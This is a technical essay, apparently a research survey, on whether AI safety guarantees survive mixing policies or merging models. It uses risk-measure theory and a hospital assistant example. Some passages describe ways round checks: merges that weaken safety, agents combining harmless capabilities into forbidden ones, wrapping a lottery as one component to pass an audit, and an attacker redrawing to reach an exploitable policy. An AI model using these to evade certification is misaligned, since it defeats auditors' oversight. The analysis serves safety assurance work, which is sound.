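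Hammoud and colleagues showed in 2024 that merging a misaligned model with aligned ones can compromise safety, a result cited in *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging* (Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues, 2026). A lottery that includes a badly aligned model also inherits some of its failures, so merges are more informative when all the parent models are well aligned.

Choudhary and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of Gemma-3-1B, a small language model from Google, to grade medical prompts on a four-level scale of harmfulness, and another to refuse harmful prompts. They then merged the two by four standard methods, weighting them equally. The last row of the table is the average of the two fine-tuned models' results, which is what an even lottery between them would achieve.

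| Model | Grades harm correctly | Refuses harmful prompts | Answers harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grading model | 77.0% | 0.8% | 100% |
| Refusing model | 0.8% | 88.0% | 73.8% |
| Merge by plain averaging | 12.7% | 81.1% | 81.0% |
| Merge by SLERP | 12.9% | 81.2% | 80.5% |
| Merge by TIES | 0.6% | 82.2% | 74.3% |
| Merge by DARE-TIES | 0.8% | 85.3% | 72.9% |
| Even lottery | 38.9% | 44.4% | 86.9% |

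The merged models kept most of the ability to refuse, far more than a lottery would, but lost nearly all of the ability to grade. Even the best of them graded worse than random guessing among four levels. Training for refusal changed the weights in each layer four to five times as much as training for grading did, and Choudhary and colleagues think this is the main reason refusal dominated the merged models.

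The refusing model had also been trained on about 29 times as many examples as the other parent. When Choudhary and colleagues retrained it on an equal number, the merged models from three of the four methods still graded at most 10.5% of prompts correctly. The DARE-TIES merge graded 20% correctly but refused only 29% of harmful prompts. These results show that equal weights in a merge need not give the two parents equal influence, but they cover only one small model and one pair of skills, and other weights might work better.

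A harmless skill can also weaken a model's safety. In *When Skills Meet Safety*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026) made 120 merged models by adding either a maths skill or an "uncensored" fine-tune to each of three base models, using four merging methods at five strengths. They measured how often each merged model complied with the same 400 harmful prompts, counting a response as compliance only if two automatic judges both labelled it unsafe.

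Mistral, the base model with the weakest safety training, complied with 48% of the prompts before merging and 51% to 65% afterwards, even when the added skill was maths. Qwen and Llama started at 20% and 17%, and adding the maths skill did not raise those rates. Ma and colleagues found that an apparent drop in the rates came largely from how the judges scored prompts about copyright. The merging method changed the results by at most 3.5 percentage points.

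The Mistral result compares a merge only with its base, not with both parents. Adding the maths changes to the base at full strength reproduces the maths model, so some of the harm may come from the fine-tuning rather than the merging.

### Is a merge at least as safe as its base?

Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, merged base models with their *instruct* versions, which are trained further to follow instructions and behave safely. They wanted to correct the overconfidence that this training causes. On some tests, the merged models were more accurate than both the base and instruct models.

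Hu and colleagues also claim that any such merge is "inherently at least as safe as the base model alone". They argue that a merge adds no new risk because anyone can already download the base model. But they offer no proof, and the base model's availability does not limit what a merged model will do. Their own measurements contradict the claim, based on nine merges for each of two models, with the weight on the instruct version rising from 10% to 90%.

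| Test | Model | Base | Nine merges | Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding toxic language (higher is safer) | Gemma | 43.2 | 43.2 to 58.2 | 86.4 |
| Avoiding toxic language (higher is safer) | Qwen | 60.3 | 57.8 to 59.3 | 82.8 |
| Hazardous knowledge (lower is safer) | Gemma | 56.2 | 57.2 to 58.8 | 56.4 |
| Hazardous knowledge (lower is safer) | Qwen | 60.8 | 60.7 to 62.5 | 58.4 |

All nine Qwen merges did worse than the base model on the toxicity test. All nine Gemma merges showed more hazardous knowledge than both parents, so with a limit of 57 on that test, both parents would pass and every merge would fail. The differences are small, at most 2.6 points, and chance may explain some of them. But whether a claim holds "inherently" should not depend on which test an evaluator picks.

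The loss of safety compared with the instruct version is much larger. A lottery that picks Gemma's instruct version 90% of the time would score about 82 on the toxicity test, while a merge in the same proportions scored 58. For Qwen, the figures are about 81 and 58.

The argument about availability also does not account for capability. Merged Gemma with an 80% weight on the instruct version solved 53% of a set of hard maths problems, compared with 16% for the base model, but it lost about two thirds of the instruct version's advantage on the toxicity test. A capable model with weakened safeguards can pose risks that a less capable base model does not. Hu and colleagues urge developers to test the safety of every merged model before using it, and this recommendation is sounder than their general claim.

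### Running several agents together

Agents that are safe separately can also be dangerous together. Suppose one hospital agent can read which patient is in which bed, and another can read the diagnosis for each bed. Neither can tell on its own which patient has which illness, but they can if they combine what they read.

Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, proves a general theorem about such cases. In Spera's framework, an agent starts with a set of capabilities, and rules determine which further capabilities follow from those it has. A set is safe if nothing forbidden ever follows from it. The theorem states that the union of two safe sets need not be safe.

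The proof needs only three capabilities, u₁, u₂ and f, and one rule, that u₁ and u₂ together give f, which is forbidden. The sets {u₁} and {u₂} are each safe because the rule requires both capabilities. Their union contains both, so it gives f. In the hospital example, u₁ is the list of patients, u₂ is the list of diagnoses and f is the link between them.

Two safe sets of capabilities can produce a forbidden one when joined only if some capability requires several others together. Spera found rules with such joint requirements in 42.6% of 900 recorded tasks in which AI systems used several tools. Spera acknowledges that security researchers have known for decades that harmless permissions can combine into dangerous ones. As a safeguard, Spera proposes listing the smallest dangerous combinations in advance and checking whether a team's joint capabilities include any of them. The check is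 fast, but compiling the list can be intractable for large systems.

Approving agents one at a time can't replace such a check. *Pandora's Toolbox or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) describes senders and receivers that are each safe alone. Sender 1 sends the number 1, and sender 2 sends 2. Each receiver runs a dangerous program if it gets its own number and otherwise stops.

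No list of approved agents can exist such that a pair is safe exactly when both agents are on it. Sender 1 with receiver 2 is safe, and so is sender 2 with receiver 1, so all four agents would have to be on the list. But the list would then also approve sender 1 with receiver 1, which is a dangerous pair. Somebody therefore has to examine the pairs themselves.

None of this contradicts the results about lotteries, because a lottery never forms the union. In each episode it runs an agent with {u₁} or an agent with {u₂}, and f follows from neither set. Likewise, a lottery over sender 1 and receiver 1 runs only one of them in each episode, so no message is both sent and read.

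This protection depends on keeping episodes separate. If the first hospital agent saves its patient list to a shared file and the next draw selects the second agent, that agent can read the file and make the forbidden link. A developer who draws a new agent for each episode must either clear any shared memory between episodes or certify that each agent is safe with whatever the others may have left there.

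## What the cases have in common

Every safety property defines the set of distributions over runs that satisfy it. A lottery's distribution is a weighted average of its components' distributions, so the property survives mixing exactly when this set is convex, meaning that it contains every weighted average of its members.

The test can be pictured using a triangle with a policy at each corner, where all three policies share a world model and a starting state. Every other point is a lottery over the three, and the more weight a policy has, the closer the point lies to its corner. Mixing two of these lotteries gives a new one on the straight line between them. The property survives mixing among these policies if, whenever two points have it, every point on the straight line between them has it too.

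The points that satisfy an average limit fill one side of a straight line (with more policies, a *half-space*), so they form a convex region. The points that satisfy several such limits fill the overlap of their half-spaces, which is also convex.

If only one of the three policies breaks an almost-sure rule, the shaded area is the opposite edge, where that policy has no weight. This edge is a *face* of the triangle, which means that if any point between the ends of a line segment in the triangle lies on the edge, both ends do too. So a lottery that obeys the rule has no component that breaks it.

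When a demand joins two conditions with "or", the shaded region consists of two half-spaces, and a line from one to the other can cross an unshaded gap. A variance limit gives the shaded region a curved boundary. In the example of Tamar and colleagues, the corners are the policies that always end at −2, 0 and 2. A variance limit of 0.5 leaves a separate shaded patch around each corner, so lines between the patches cross unshaded space.

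### What a compliant lottery reveals about its components

The middle column of the following table is for a developer with certified components, and the last column is for an auditor who has measured only the lottery. The table excludes components with zero weight, and its probability limits are strictly between 0% and 100%.

| Property | Does the lottery have it if all components do? | Do all components have it if the lottery does? |
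|---|---|---|
| Limit on an average | Yes | No, but at least one does |
| Limit on the probability of an event | Yes | No, but at least one does |
| Almost-sure rule | Yes | Yes |
| Limit on a worst-case expectation | Yes | No, and perhaps none does |
| Limit on a quantile (VaR) | Yes | No, but at least one does |
| Limit on variance | No | No, but at least one does |
| Limit on CVaR | No | No, but at least one does |
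| Nested probabilities: risk limit at every point | Yes | No, and perhaps none does |
| Nested probabilities: advance notice of a handover | No | No, and perhaps none does |
| Independence of two events | No | No, and perhaps none does |

A lottery's variance or CVaR is never below the weighted average of its components' variances or CVaRs, so at least one component's is no higher than the lottery's. The others can be far higher. For example, if a lottery gives 99% of the weight to a policy that never loses anything and 1% to a policy that always loses 5, the lottery's CVaR for the worst 5% of runs is (1% × 5)/5% = 1, but the second policy's CVaR is 5.

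Wang and Wu (2022) name the two conditions in *Quasi-convexity in mixtures for generalized rank-dependent functions*. A risk measure is *quasi-convex in mixtures* if a lottery's value never exceeds the highest value among its components, so if every component meets an upper limit, the lottery does too. It is *quasi-concave in mixtures* if a lottery's value is never below the lowest value among its components, so a lottery that meets an upper limit has at least one component that meets it. Averages and quantiles have both properties, while variance and CVaR are only quasi-concave. A worst-case expectation, which is the highest average cost over several models or adversaries, is only quasi-convex, so a secret draw between the two throws in the snowball game can meet a limit that neither throw meets alone.

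A lottery can also give reliable advance notice of a handover when none of its component policies does. Suppose every run must reach a state from which a handover is at least 90% likely at the next step. Policy 1 moves to state u in 95% of runs and to state v in the rest, and hands over at the next step only from u. Policy 2 moves to v in 95% of runs and to u in the rest, and hands over only from v. Each policy alone gives notice in only 95% of its runs, so neither meets the requirement. Under an even lottery, a system at u is running policy 1 with probability 95%, so a handover is 95% likely to come next. The same is true at v with policy 2, so every run gives the required warning.

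Independence can arise in the same way. Suppose that under one policy, two alarms both fail in half the runs and both work in the other half. Under a second policy, exactly one alarm fails in every run, and each alarm fails equally often. An even lottery between the two policies makes all four combinations of working and failing alarms equally likely, so the alarms fail independently.

An auditor who measures only a lottery's VaR can overlook a bad component with a small weight. CVaR is more sensitive. Shapiro and Li (2026) show in *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization* that an arbitrarily small probability of a large enough loss can raise CVaR by any amount.

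### Requirements that amount to an average limit

If the shaded and unshaded parts of the triangle are both convex, the boundary between them is a straight line. The requirement is then equivalent to a limit on some average, even if it isn't written as one.

Weber (2003), in *Distribution-Invariant Risk Measures, Information, and Dynamic Consistency*, proved a general version of this for financial risk measures, which measure how much money an investor must add to a position to make it acceptable. Suppose every lottery over acceptable positions is acceptable and every lottery over rejected positions is rejected. Under some technical conditions, one can then assign a penalty to each size of loss so that a position is acceptable exactly when its expected penalty is at most some number z.

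The proof derives the penalties from the points where acceptance turns into rejection, much as Choo and colleagues learn a stakeholder's requirement. Suppose a regulator accepts a loss of €1 million with a probability of at most 1%, and otherwise no loss. Let the penalty be 0 for no loss and 1 for losing €1 million, which makes z = 0.01. If the regulator accepts a loss of €10 million with a probability of at most 0.05%, the penalty for that loss must be 0.01/0.0005 = 20. These penalties also determine which combinations of risks are acceptable. A 0.5% chance of losing €1 million together with a 0.025% chance of losing €10 million has an expected penalty of 0.005 + 0.005 = 0.01, so it is just acceptable.

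A quantile limit fits the theorem because it can be expressed as a penalty of 1 for any loss above the permitted amount and 0 for any other loss. A CVaR limit does not fit, because a lottery over positions that each meet the limit can violate it.

An almost-sure rule doesn't fit either, since Weber assumes that any loss becomes acceptable if its probability is small enough and the alternative is good enough. Delbaen, Bellini and colleagues (2018), in *Risk Measures with the CxLS property*, drop this assumption for measures under which diversification never adds risk. They allow infinite penalties, which stay infinite under any positive weight. One of their examples uses a single expected penalty to require both that a position's average result is at least 0 and that its result falls below −1 with probability zero.

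The theorem also suggests a compromise for regulators who want to approve components only once but still care how large the rare losses are. They can limit an *expectile*, which weighs the average excess above a level c against the average shortfall below it. With weights of 95% and 5%, a loss L meets the limit c if

19 × E[max(L − c, 0)] ≤ E[max(c − L, 0)].

An expectile limit is an average limit, so it survives mixing. In the CVaR example, policy A always loses 1, and policy B loses 5 in 1% of runs and nothing otherwise. Both meet an expectile limit of 1, and so does every lottery over them. If B's rare loss were 50, B would fail this limit but still meet a limit on its VaR for the worst 5%. The drawback is that harmless runs lower a policy's expectile, so enough of them can offset a rare disaster.

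### Convex level sets and the scoring of forecasts

Finance researchers often study a related property called *convex level sets*. A risk measure has this property if mixing two distributions with the same value always produces a distribution with that value. Whether a limit survives mixing depends instead on the *acceptance set*, which contains every distribution whose value is at most the limit.

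A measure can have convex acceptance sets without convex level sets. Suppose a policy's value is the larger of its two average costs. A policy with average costs of 1 and 0 and a policy with average costs of 0 and 1 both have a value of 1, but choosing between them with equal probability makes both average costs 0.5, so the mixture has a value of 0.5. If two policies meet an upper limit on this measure, any mixture of them does too, even though its value may differ from theirs.

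The opposite can happen with Lambda-quantiles, which Bellini and Liebrich (2026) study in *Lambda-Quantiles Under the Microscope*. Like VaR, a Lambda-quantile is the smallest amount x such that the loss is at most x in a required share of runs, but the required share, Λ(x), can depend on x. Suppose Λ(x) is 50% when x is below 2 and 90% when x is 2 or more.

| Policy | Loss at most 1 | Loss at most 2 | Lambda-quantile |
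|---|---|---|---|
| C: loses 1 or 10, equally often | 50% | 50% | 1 |
| D: loses 2 in 90% of runs, otherwise 10 | 0% | 90% | 2 |
| Even lottery over C and D | 25% | 70% | 10 |

C and D both meet a limit of 2, but the lottery's value is 10, so it fails. A policy meets this limit if its loss is either below 2 in half the runs or at most 2 in 90% of them. A limit line for accidents requires all its conditions to hold, so it survives mixing. A limit on a Lambda-quantile also survives if Λ never rises, because it then reduces to one limit on a probability.

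Yet this Lambda-quantile has convex level sets. If two policies both have the value 2, neither reaches the required share below 2 and both reach it at 2, so the same is true of every lottery over them. Bellini and Liebrich prove that this argument holds whenever Λ does not drop immediately to the right of any point. If Λ drops and then rises again, two distributions can alternately reach it at points ever closer to the drop, while their mixture reaches it at none of them.

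Delbaen and colleagues show that convex level sets imply convex acceptance sets for measures that never fall when losses rise and that increase by exactly k when every loss increases by k. If two policies are acceptable, adding a constant to the losses of the less risky one can give both the same value. Their lottery then has this value too, and removing the constant can't raise it. The argument doesn't apply to Lambda-quantiles because adding a constant to the losses can change the required share.

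Researchers care about convex level sets because they affect how forecasts can be compared. A measure is *elicitable* if there is a scoring rule whose expected score is lowest only for the correct forecast. For the mean, squared error is such a rule. *Elicitability and its Application in Risk Management* (Brehmer, 2017) gives a short proof that every elicitable measure has convex level sets. The expected score under a lottery is the weighted average of the expected scores under its components, so a forecast that is best for each component is also best for the lottery. The converse needs extra conditions, because the most common value of a distribution has convex level sets but is not elicitable.

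Neither variance nor CVaR is elicitable, so an auditor can't rank rival forecasts of a system's CVaR by such a score alone. Partly for this reason, *On the Measurement of Economic Tail Risk* (Kou and Peng, 2014) proposes that bank regulators replace CVaR with *median shortfall*, the median loss in the worst cases. The median shortfall for the worst 5% of runs is the VaR for the worst 2.5%, so limits on it survive mixing. But policy B's median shortfall is zero however large its rare loss is. Kou and Peng point out that CVaR can also stay the same as a loss grows, if the loss's probability shrinks in proportion. CVaR does rise, though, when only the size of the loss grows.

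Delbaen and colleagues confirm that expectiles are the only elicitable measures that are also *coherent*, meaning that they never penalize diversification and they double when all losses double. Bellini and Liebrich prove that Lambda-quantiles are elicitable among distributions that have a finite mean and cross Λ exactly once. Policy C's distribution is outside this class because it reaches the required share at 1 and falls short again at 2.

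Some measures are elicitable only when paired with another measure. Brehmer shows how to score forecasts of variance together with the mean, and of CVaR together with the matching quantile. For a limit on variance to survive mixing, the components need to have the same mean. For a limit on CVaR to survive, they need to have the same matching quantile.

### Shared certificates

Several properties that fail under mixing have the same form. A policy has the property if it satisfies a limit on an average for *some* number, and different policies may need different numbers.

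Variance, for example, is the minimum over r of the average squared distance from r, reached when r is the mean. A variance limit of c therefore means that E[(X − r)²] ≤ c for some r. By the minimization formula for CVaR, a CVaR limit of c likewise means that t + E[max(L − t, 0)]/α ≤ c for some threshold t. Each value of r or t defines a half-space, and the union of these half-spaces is the set that satisfies the limit.

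The repair is to fix the number in advance and certify every component against it. The requirement then becomes an ordinary limit on an average, which survives mixing. The lottery's own best number may differ from the shared one, but this can only make its variance or CVaR lower than the certified bound.

Suppose the hospital wants the variance of its robot's travel time to be at most 13 and tells all suppliers to use 12 minutes as the reference value. The average squared distance from 12 is the variance plus the squared gap between the mean and 12.

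| Route | Mean time | Variance | Average squared distance from 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main corridor | 10 | 9 | 13 |
| Lift | 14 | 9 | 13 |
| Back corridor | 12 | 13 | 13 |
| Long detour | 16 | 0 | 16 |

The first three routes pass, so every lottery over them has a variance of at most 13. The earlier method, which subtracts a quarter of the squared difference in means from the limit, would have capped each route's variance at 9 and excluded the back corridor. The detour fails even though its time never varies. It should fail, because an even lottery over the detour and the main corridor has a variance of 4.5 + 9 = 13.5.

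For CVaR, the suppliers have to use the same threshold t. The next table gives t + E[max(L − t, 0)]/5% for policies A and B. The larger value is an upper bound on the CVaR of every lottery over A and B.

| Shared threshold | Policy A | Policy B | Bound for every lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 1 | 20 |
| 0.96 | 1.76 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 2 | 2.6 | 2.6 |

With a threshold of 1, a regulator whose CVaR limit is 1.8 can approve both policies and let stakeholders choose any weights. Requiring each policy to meet half that limit, 0.9, would exclude both, because each has a CVaR of 1.

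For a finite list of components, the minimax theorem of game theory implies that the lowest bound any shared threshold can give equals the highest CVaR any lottery over the components can reach, here about 1.77. So if every lottery meets the limit, some shared threshold proves it. The same is true of variance and its reference value. In practice, however, somebody has to choose the threshold or reference value before all the suppliers are known, and changing it requires new proofs for every component.

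The earlier remedies for independence and for demands joined by "or" follow the same pattern. For two alarms, the components share the failure probability of one alarm, and fixing that number makes independence a condition on averages. For "or", the components all satisfy the same alternative. In principle, a developer can divide any property into convex pieces in this way, but this helps only if a single piece contains enough good policies.

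Switching policies during an episode needs a different proof, but the repair is similar. A proof that one policy is safe from the starting state relies on a set of states that the policy never leaves, and each policy may have a different set. The developer has to prove that, from any state in a shared set of safe states that includes the starting state, every policy moves only to states in that set.

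The hospital's "always left" and "always right" policies have no such set, because a right turn after a left leads into the operating theatre. The developer can change both policies so that at the second junction they repeat the first turn, whichever policy made it. The shared set then contains the start, the second junction after either turn, and the ward. The robot can safely redraw its policy at each junction. If the policies are imperfect and each leaves the shared set with probability at most ε per step, the system leaves it within n steps with probability at most nε, however often it switches policies.

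## Whether every policy in a lottery should meet every hard floor

A hard floor is a requirement that stakeholders refuse to trade against other benefits. People who agree on every floor may still disagree about what has to meet it. There are three possible rules:

- *Component rule*: every policy in the lottery must meet every floor by itself.
- *Lottery rule*: only the lottery as a whole must meet the floors.
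- *Split rule*: every policy must meet each floor that says "never", while limits on averages apply only to the lottery.

Suppose a hospital wants an AI assistant to answer patients' questions about their medication. The assistant must never change a prescription without a doctor's approval. It may give wrong advice in at most 0.5% of conversations and refer patients to a doctor needlessly in at most 20%. The hospital can choose from four policies, with these invented figures:

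| Policy | Unapproved prescription changes | Wrong advice | Needless referrals | Floor it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Never | 0.1% | 30% | Referrals |
| Balanced | Never | 0.4% | 18% | None |
| Quick | Never | 0.9% | 8% | Wrong advice |
| Bold | 1 in 10,000 conversations | 0.4% | 8% | Prescriptions |

Unless stated otherwise, the hospital makes a new draw for each conversation.

### Which lotteries each rule allows

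The component rule allows only Balanced, so there is no lottery to run. The split rule also allows lotteries that include Careful or Quick, as long as the averages stay within the limits. The allowed lottery with the fewest needless referrals uses Balanced 80% of the time and Quick 20%. It gives wrong advice in 0.5% of conversations and refers patients needlessly in 16%. Over 100,000 conversations, that means 2,000 fewer needless referrals than with Balanced alone, but 100 more cases of wrong advice.

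If "never" means probability zero, the lottery rule allows exactly the same lotteries as the split rule. Any positive weight on Bold gives the lottery a positive probability of changing a prescription without approval, so both rules exclude Bold.

The two rules differ once the hospital accepts a small rate instead of zero, perhaps because no test can prove zero. Suppose it reads "never" as at most 1 in 100,000 conversations. Bold's rate is ten times that, so the split rule still excludes it. But the lottery rule now allows Bold a weight of up to 10%.

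| Rule | Meaning of "never" | Lottery with the fewest needless referrals | Wrong advice | Needless referrals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Component | Either | Balanced only | 0.4% | 18% |
| Split | Either | 80% Balanced, 20% Quick | 0.5% | 16% |
| Lottery | Probability zero | 80% Balanced, 20% Quick | 0.5% | 16% |
| Lottery | At most 1 in 100,000 | 70% Balanced, 20% Quick, 10% Bold | 0.5% | 15% |

The lottery in the last row makes one unapproved change per 100,000 conversations on average, and Bold makes all of them.

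A party who favours the component rule can still bargain over lotteries with parties who don't. In their companion paper, Teh and Goldberg prove that any requirement on an expected score that allows some lotteries and rules out others is one of two kinds. The first kind allows some lotteries that give weight to every policy on the menu. The second bans certain policies and allows every lottery over the rest. The component rule turns limits of the first kind into bans. For example, a patients' group that wants at most 0.5% wrong advice on average can accept Quick with a weight of 20%. If the group wants every policy to meet that limit, it bans Quick, and the search procedures can handle the ban like any other requirement.

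### Patients who draw the riskier policy

The most direct argument for the component rule is that patients get advice from the policy the lottery draws, not from an average of the policies. With 80% Balanced and 20% Quick, one conversation in five goes to Quick, which gives wrong advice at nearly twice the permitted rate.

Philosophers distinguish between judging a risk *ex ante*, before the draw, and *ex post*, after it. Before the draw, every patient faces the same 0.5% risk, which is within the limit, so people who judge *ex ante* can accept the lottery. After the draw, some patients face 0.4% and others 0.9%, which gives people who judge *ex post* a reason to object.

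However, the *ex post* view gives no reason to judge after the draw but before the conversation, and a defender of the component rule needs one. Balanced also gives wrong advice in 4 of every 1,000 conversations, and the patients it misleads are no better off than those whom Quick misleads.

One possible answer is that the hospital can still act at that point by finding out which patients have the riskier policy and moving them, whereas it can't know in advance which of Balanced's patients will get bad advice. This matters most when a draw lasts a long time. If conversations are independent, a patient who keeps Quick for 50 of them has a 36% chance of getting wrong advice at least once, compared with 22% if there is a new draw each time. In a single short conversation, there is little time to act, so the objection is weaker.

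The component rule also depends on what counts as a component. A developer could build the lottery over Balanced and Quick into a single program that makes the same random choice internally. This program gives wrong advice in 0.5% of conversations, so it meets every floor and passes as one component, although nothing changes for patients. An auditor could require that the floors hold after any initial draw, but the program could instead make its random choices later in the conversation.

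The auditor therefore needs a rule for where one system ends and another begins. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) lists how to draw system boundaries as an unsolved problem.

### Who answers for the draw and the weights

If Quick misleads a patient, an inquiry will find that somebody approved a policy known to exceed the limit. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026) makes a related point about *collective consent*, the question of which options a society should tolerate. In its model, society only rules out the indefensible options and somebody else later chooses among the rest, so each remaining option must be defensible on its own.

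That reasoning is strongest when the people who approve the policies don't control the later choice. A regulator who approves the weights together with the policies knows the resulting average risk and can take responsibility for it. If the hospital may choose any weights it likes, the regulator has in effect approved Quick for every patient.

Weights can also change after approval. This can break a limit on an average under the other two rules, but not under the component rule, which therefore requires no new proof. If Quick's weight rises from 20% to 30%, wrong advice rises to 0.55%. If Balanced goes offline and Quick takes over its conversations, the rate is 0.9%. Such changes are a realistic concern because, as Choo and colleagues note, deployed systems frequently include routing between models and fallback modes.

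If the components' rates are known, checking new weights takes one line of arithmetic, and software can refuse any weights outside the permitted range. This is less reassuring if the rates are rough estimates, or if a customer measured them on private data that the operator can't see.

The hospital might also draw one policy for everybody each month, in which case all its patients would get Quick in one month out of five. The certificate can prevent this by specifying how often the hospital draws and for whom.

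Users who redraw on purpose are harder to deal with. Suppose someone who wants to trick the assistant into changing a prescription knows that only Bold can be tricked. If Bold has a 10% weight, that person has a 65% chance of reaching it at least once in ten conversations. The hospital could keep each user on one policy, but then patients who draw a risky policy would keep it, and a determined attacker could open more accounts. A small weight therefore gives little protection against deliberate misuse, so each component should have to meet the floor for harms of this kind.

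### What the component rule costs

The component rule can exclude every policy. Each of the three policies other than Balanced breaks a floor, so without Balanced the hospital would have no assistant. The split rule would still allow lotteries over Careful and Quick with a weight of 50% to 54.5% on Careful. An even lottery gives wrong advice in 0.5% of conversations and refers patients needlessly in 19%.

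Defenders of the component rule can answer that an empty menu is useful because the developer learns that a better policy is needed. But that policy may take years to build, and patients need answers in the meantime. Teh and Goldberg point out that the current system is itself one of the alternatives, so keeping it is still a choice. If patients now call a helpline that gives wrong advice in 1% of calls, rejecting every lottery leaves them worse off by the hospital's own measure.

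Even when some policies pass, the component rule discards lotteries that meet every stated limit, such as 80% Balanced and 20% Quick. A patients' group that objects to this lottery wants a requirement the hospital didn't write down, that no patient should ever deal with a policy whose rate is above 0.5%. The group should state this requirement before the bargaining starts.

A compromise between a ban and an average limit is to cap the probability that the lottery picks an unsafe option. Teh and Goldberg mention a cap of 1/10. In the hospital example, capping the combined weight of Quick and Bold at 10% would allow a mix of 90% Balanced and 10% Quick, with 0.45% wrong advice and 17% needless referrals. Unlike an average limit, the cap directly limits how many patients face the higher risk.

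The component rule also doesn't guarantee limits on variance or on the average loss in the worst cases, because a mixture can exceed these limits even when every policy in it meets them.

Suppose the hospital has 1,000 conversations a day and draws one policy each morning. To keep referrals steady, it limits the standard deviation of needless referrals to 20 a day. If conversations are independent, Careful's standard deviation is about 14 and Quick's is about 9, so both meet the limit. But an even lottery produces about 300 needless referrals on days when it draws Careful and 80 when it draws Quick, so its standard deviation is about 111. Drawing a new policy for each conversation would reduce that to about 12. Under any of the three rules, somebody must therefore check such limits for the lottery itself, including its schedule of draws, or certify all the component policies against a shared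 reference value.

For ordinary averages, the split rule seems the best default if the operator can't change the weights or the schedule without a new check. If nobody can enforce that, the component rule is worth using despite its drawbacks. If a "never" requirement has been relaxed to allow a small probability, that limit should apply to each policy, because otherwise a developer can include a policy like Bold by giving it a low weight.

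### Floors for groups of users

An average over all users can hide a group that fares badly. Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* with data from LMArena, a website where people vote for the better of two chatbots' answers.

A *maximal lottery* is a lottery over models that wins at least half of such votes, on average, against every rival model. When Khalaf and colleagues computed it from the votes in all languages together, it gave all the weight to Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was the strongest model on average but did much worse for some language groups. A *robust lottery* maximizes the lowest win rate in any group against any rival. It spread the weight over four models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Opus 4) and raised the win rate in the worst-served group.

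They illustrate this with three models and two groups of voters. English speakers prefer Model 1 to Model 2, Model 1 to Model 3, and Model 2 to Model 3, each in 80% of votes. Spanish speakers prefer Model 1 to Model 2, Model 2 to Model 3, and Model 3 to Model 1, also in 80% of votes each. If English speakers cast even slightly more than half of the votes, the maximal lottery is Model 1 alone. Spanish speakers then get a model that wins only 20% of their votes against Model 3.

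The robust lottery for these figures gives Model 1 a weight of 2/3 and Model 2 a weight of 1/3. Among Spanish speakers, the lottery's win rate against Model 3 is 2/3 × 20% + 1/3 × 80% = 40%. Its win rate is at least 40% in every group against every rival.

This supports setting floors for each group, but not the component rule. Alone, each of the three models wins only 20% of the votes against some rival in some group. If a regulator demanded at least 30% in every group against every rival, the component rule would reject all three models, while the robust lottery would pass easily. The lottery does better than either model it mixes because their weaknesses differ. But these votes measure what users prefer, and a group may be less willing to accept such averaging when the issue is harm.

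### How people judge random choices between acceptable options

Psychologists have tested how people react when someone chooses at random between two policies. The results matter because a lottery may need public support as well as a proof.

In 2019, Meyer and colleagues reported 16 studies with 5,873 participants, covering nine domains including health and education. According to the summary quoted in *Are randomised controlled trials ethical?*, people often approved of giving everyone policy A or giving everyone policy B, but disapproved of a randomized experiment to find out which was better. Each participant read about only one of these three decisions and rated how appropriate it was, as Nautilus' *Our Aversion to A/B Testing on Humans Is Dangerous* explains.

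In one scenario, a doctor prescribes either Drug A or Drug B to all patients, or randomizes between the two for a year and then chooses. Marginal Revolution's *Why Do Experiments Make People Uneasy?* (2019) points out that participants had no obvious reason to prefer either drug, yet they rated the experiment as less appropriate.

In *Experimentation Aversion*, Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019) object that such averages can be misleading. Suppose an experiment gives people a dessert with either dairy or peanuts. If 30% of people can't eat dairy and a different 30% can't eat peanuts, then 30% will object to each dessert but 60% will object to the experiment, even though nobody in this example dislikes experiments as such.

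Dietvorst and colleagues argue that the experiment should be compared with the policy each participant likes least. Meyer and colleagues had asked each participant about only one decision, so Dietvorst and colleagues had to estimate this comparison. They asked 99 new people to rate both policies in each scenario, then used the correlation between the two ratings to pair up ratings from the original data. In the seven scenarios they reanalysed, the experiments had an average rating of 3.48 and the less-liked policies 3.44, so the aversion to experiments disappeared.

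The other two scenarios were the doctor's drugs and a hospital director who reminds doctors of safety precautions with either badges or posters. Dietvorst and colleagues think the description of the experiment in these two scenarios gives people an extra reason to object. The doctor seems unsure how to treat patients only in the experiment, and it is only there that the director knows of two life-saving measures and withholds one from each group for no stated reason. Meyer's team disputed that the new analysis corrected an error. They described it as an additional exercise that combined new data with some of their own and led to a different conclusion.

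In *Critical Condition*, Mislavsky, Dietvorst and Simonsohn report six studies on changes to company policies. They found that when people accepted all the policies in an experiment, they also accepted the experiment, even if it involved deception, unequal outcomes and a lack of consent. When people found one of the policies unacceptable, they also rejected the experiment, but less strongly than the policy itself.

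Meyer and three co-authors then had each participant judge both the policies and the experiment. Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020), quoted in *Is randomization repugnant?*, describe five such studies, all with preregistered analysis plans. Many people objected to an experiment while approving of both policies in it. The dessert example can't explain this, because the same people judged the policies and the experiment.

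Mazar and colleagues later repeated the original study, added six variations, and concluded that experiment aversion is neither generalizable nor robust. Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023), in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon*, reply that the exact repetition reproduced the effect. The variations differed from the original in several ways, such as asking participants to rate several hospitals on six questions instead of one.

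The component rule probably removes the main source of objections to a lottery over policies, since both sides agree that one unacceptable policy makes people reject the whole. Some objections may remain if some people dislike the random choice itself. People's milder reaction to experiments with one bad policy also suggests that they object somewhat less when the chance of getting that policy is low.

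The dessert example also applies to the hospital. An even lottery over Careful and Quick meets both average limits, but it can attract more opposition than either policy alone, because doctors may object to Careful's many referrals and patients to Quick's wrong advice. However, the surveys concern experiments that somebody in authority imposes to learn something. People may judge a lottery differently if the affected parties negotiated it as a compromise.

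### What developers and regulators assess now

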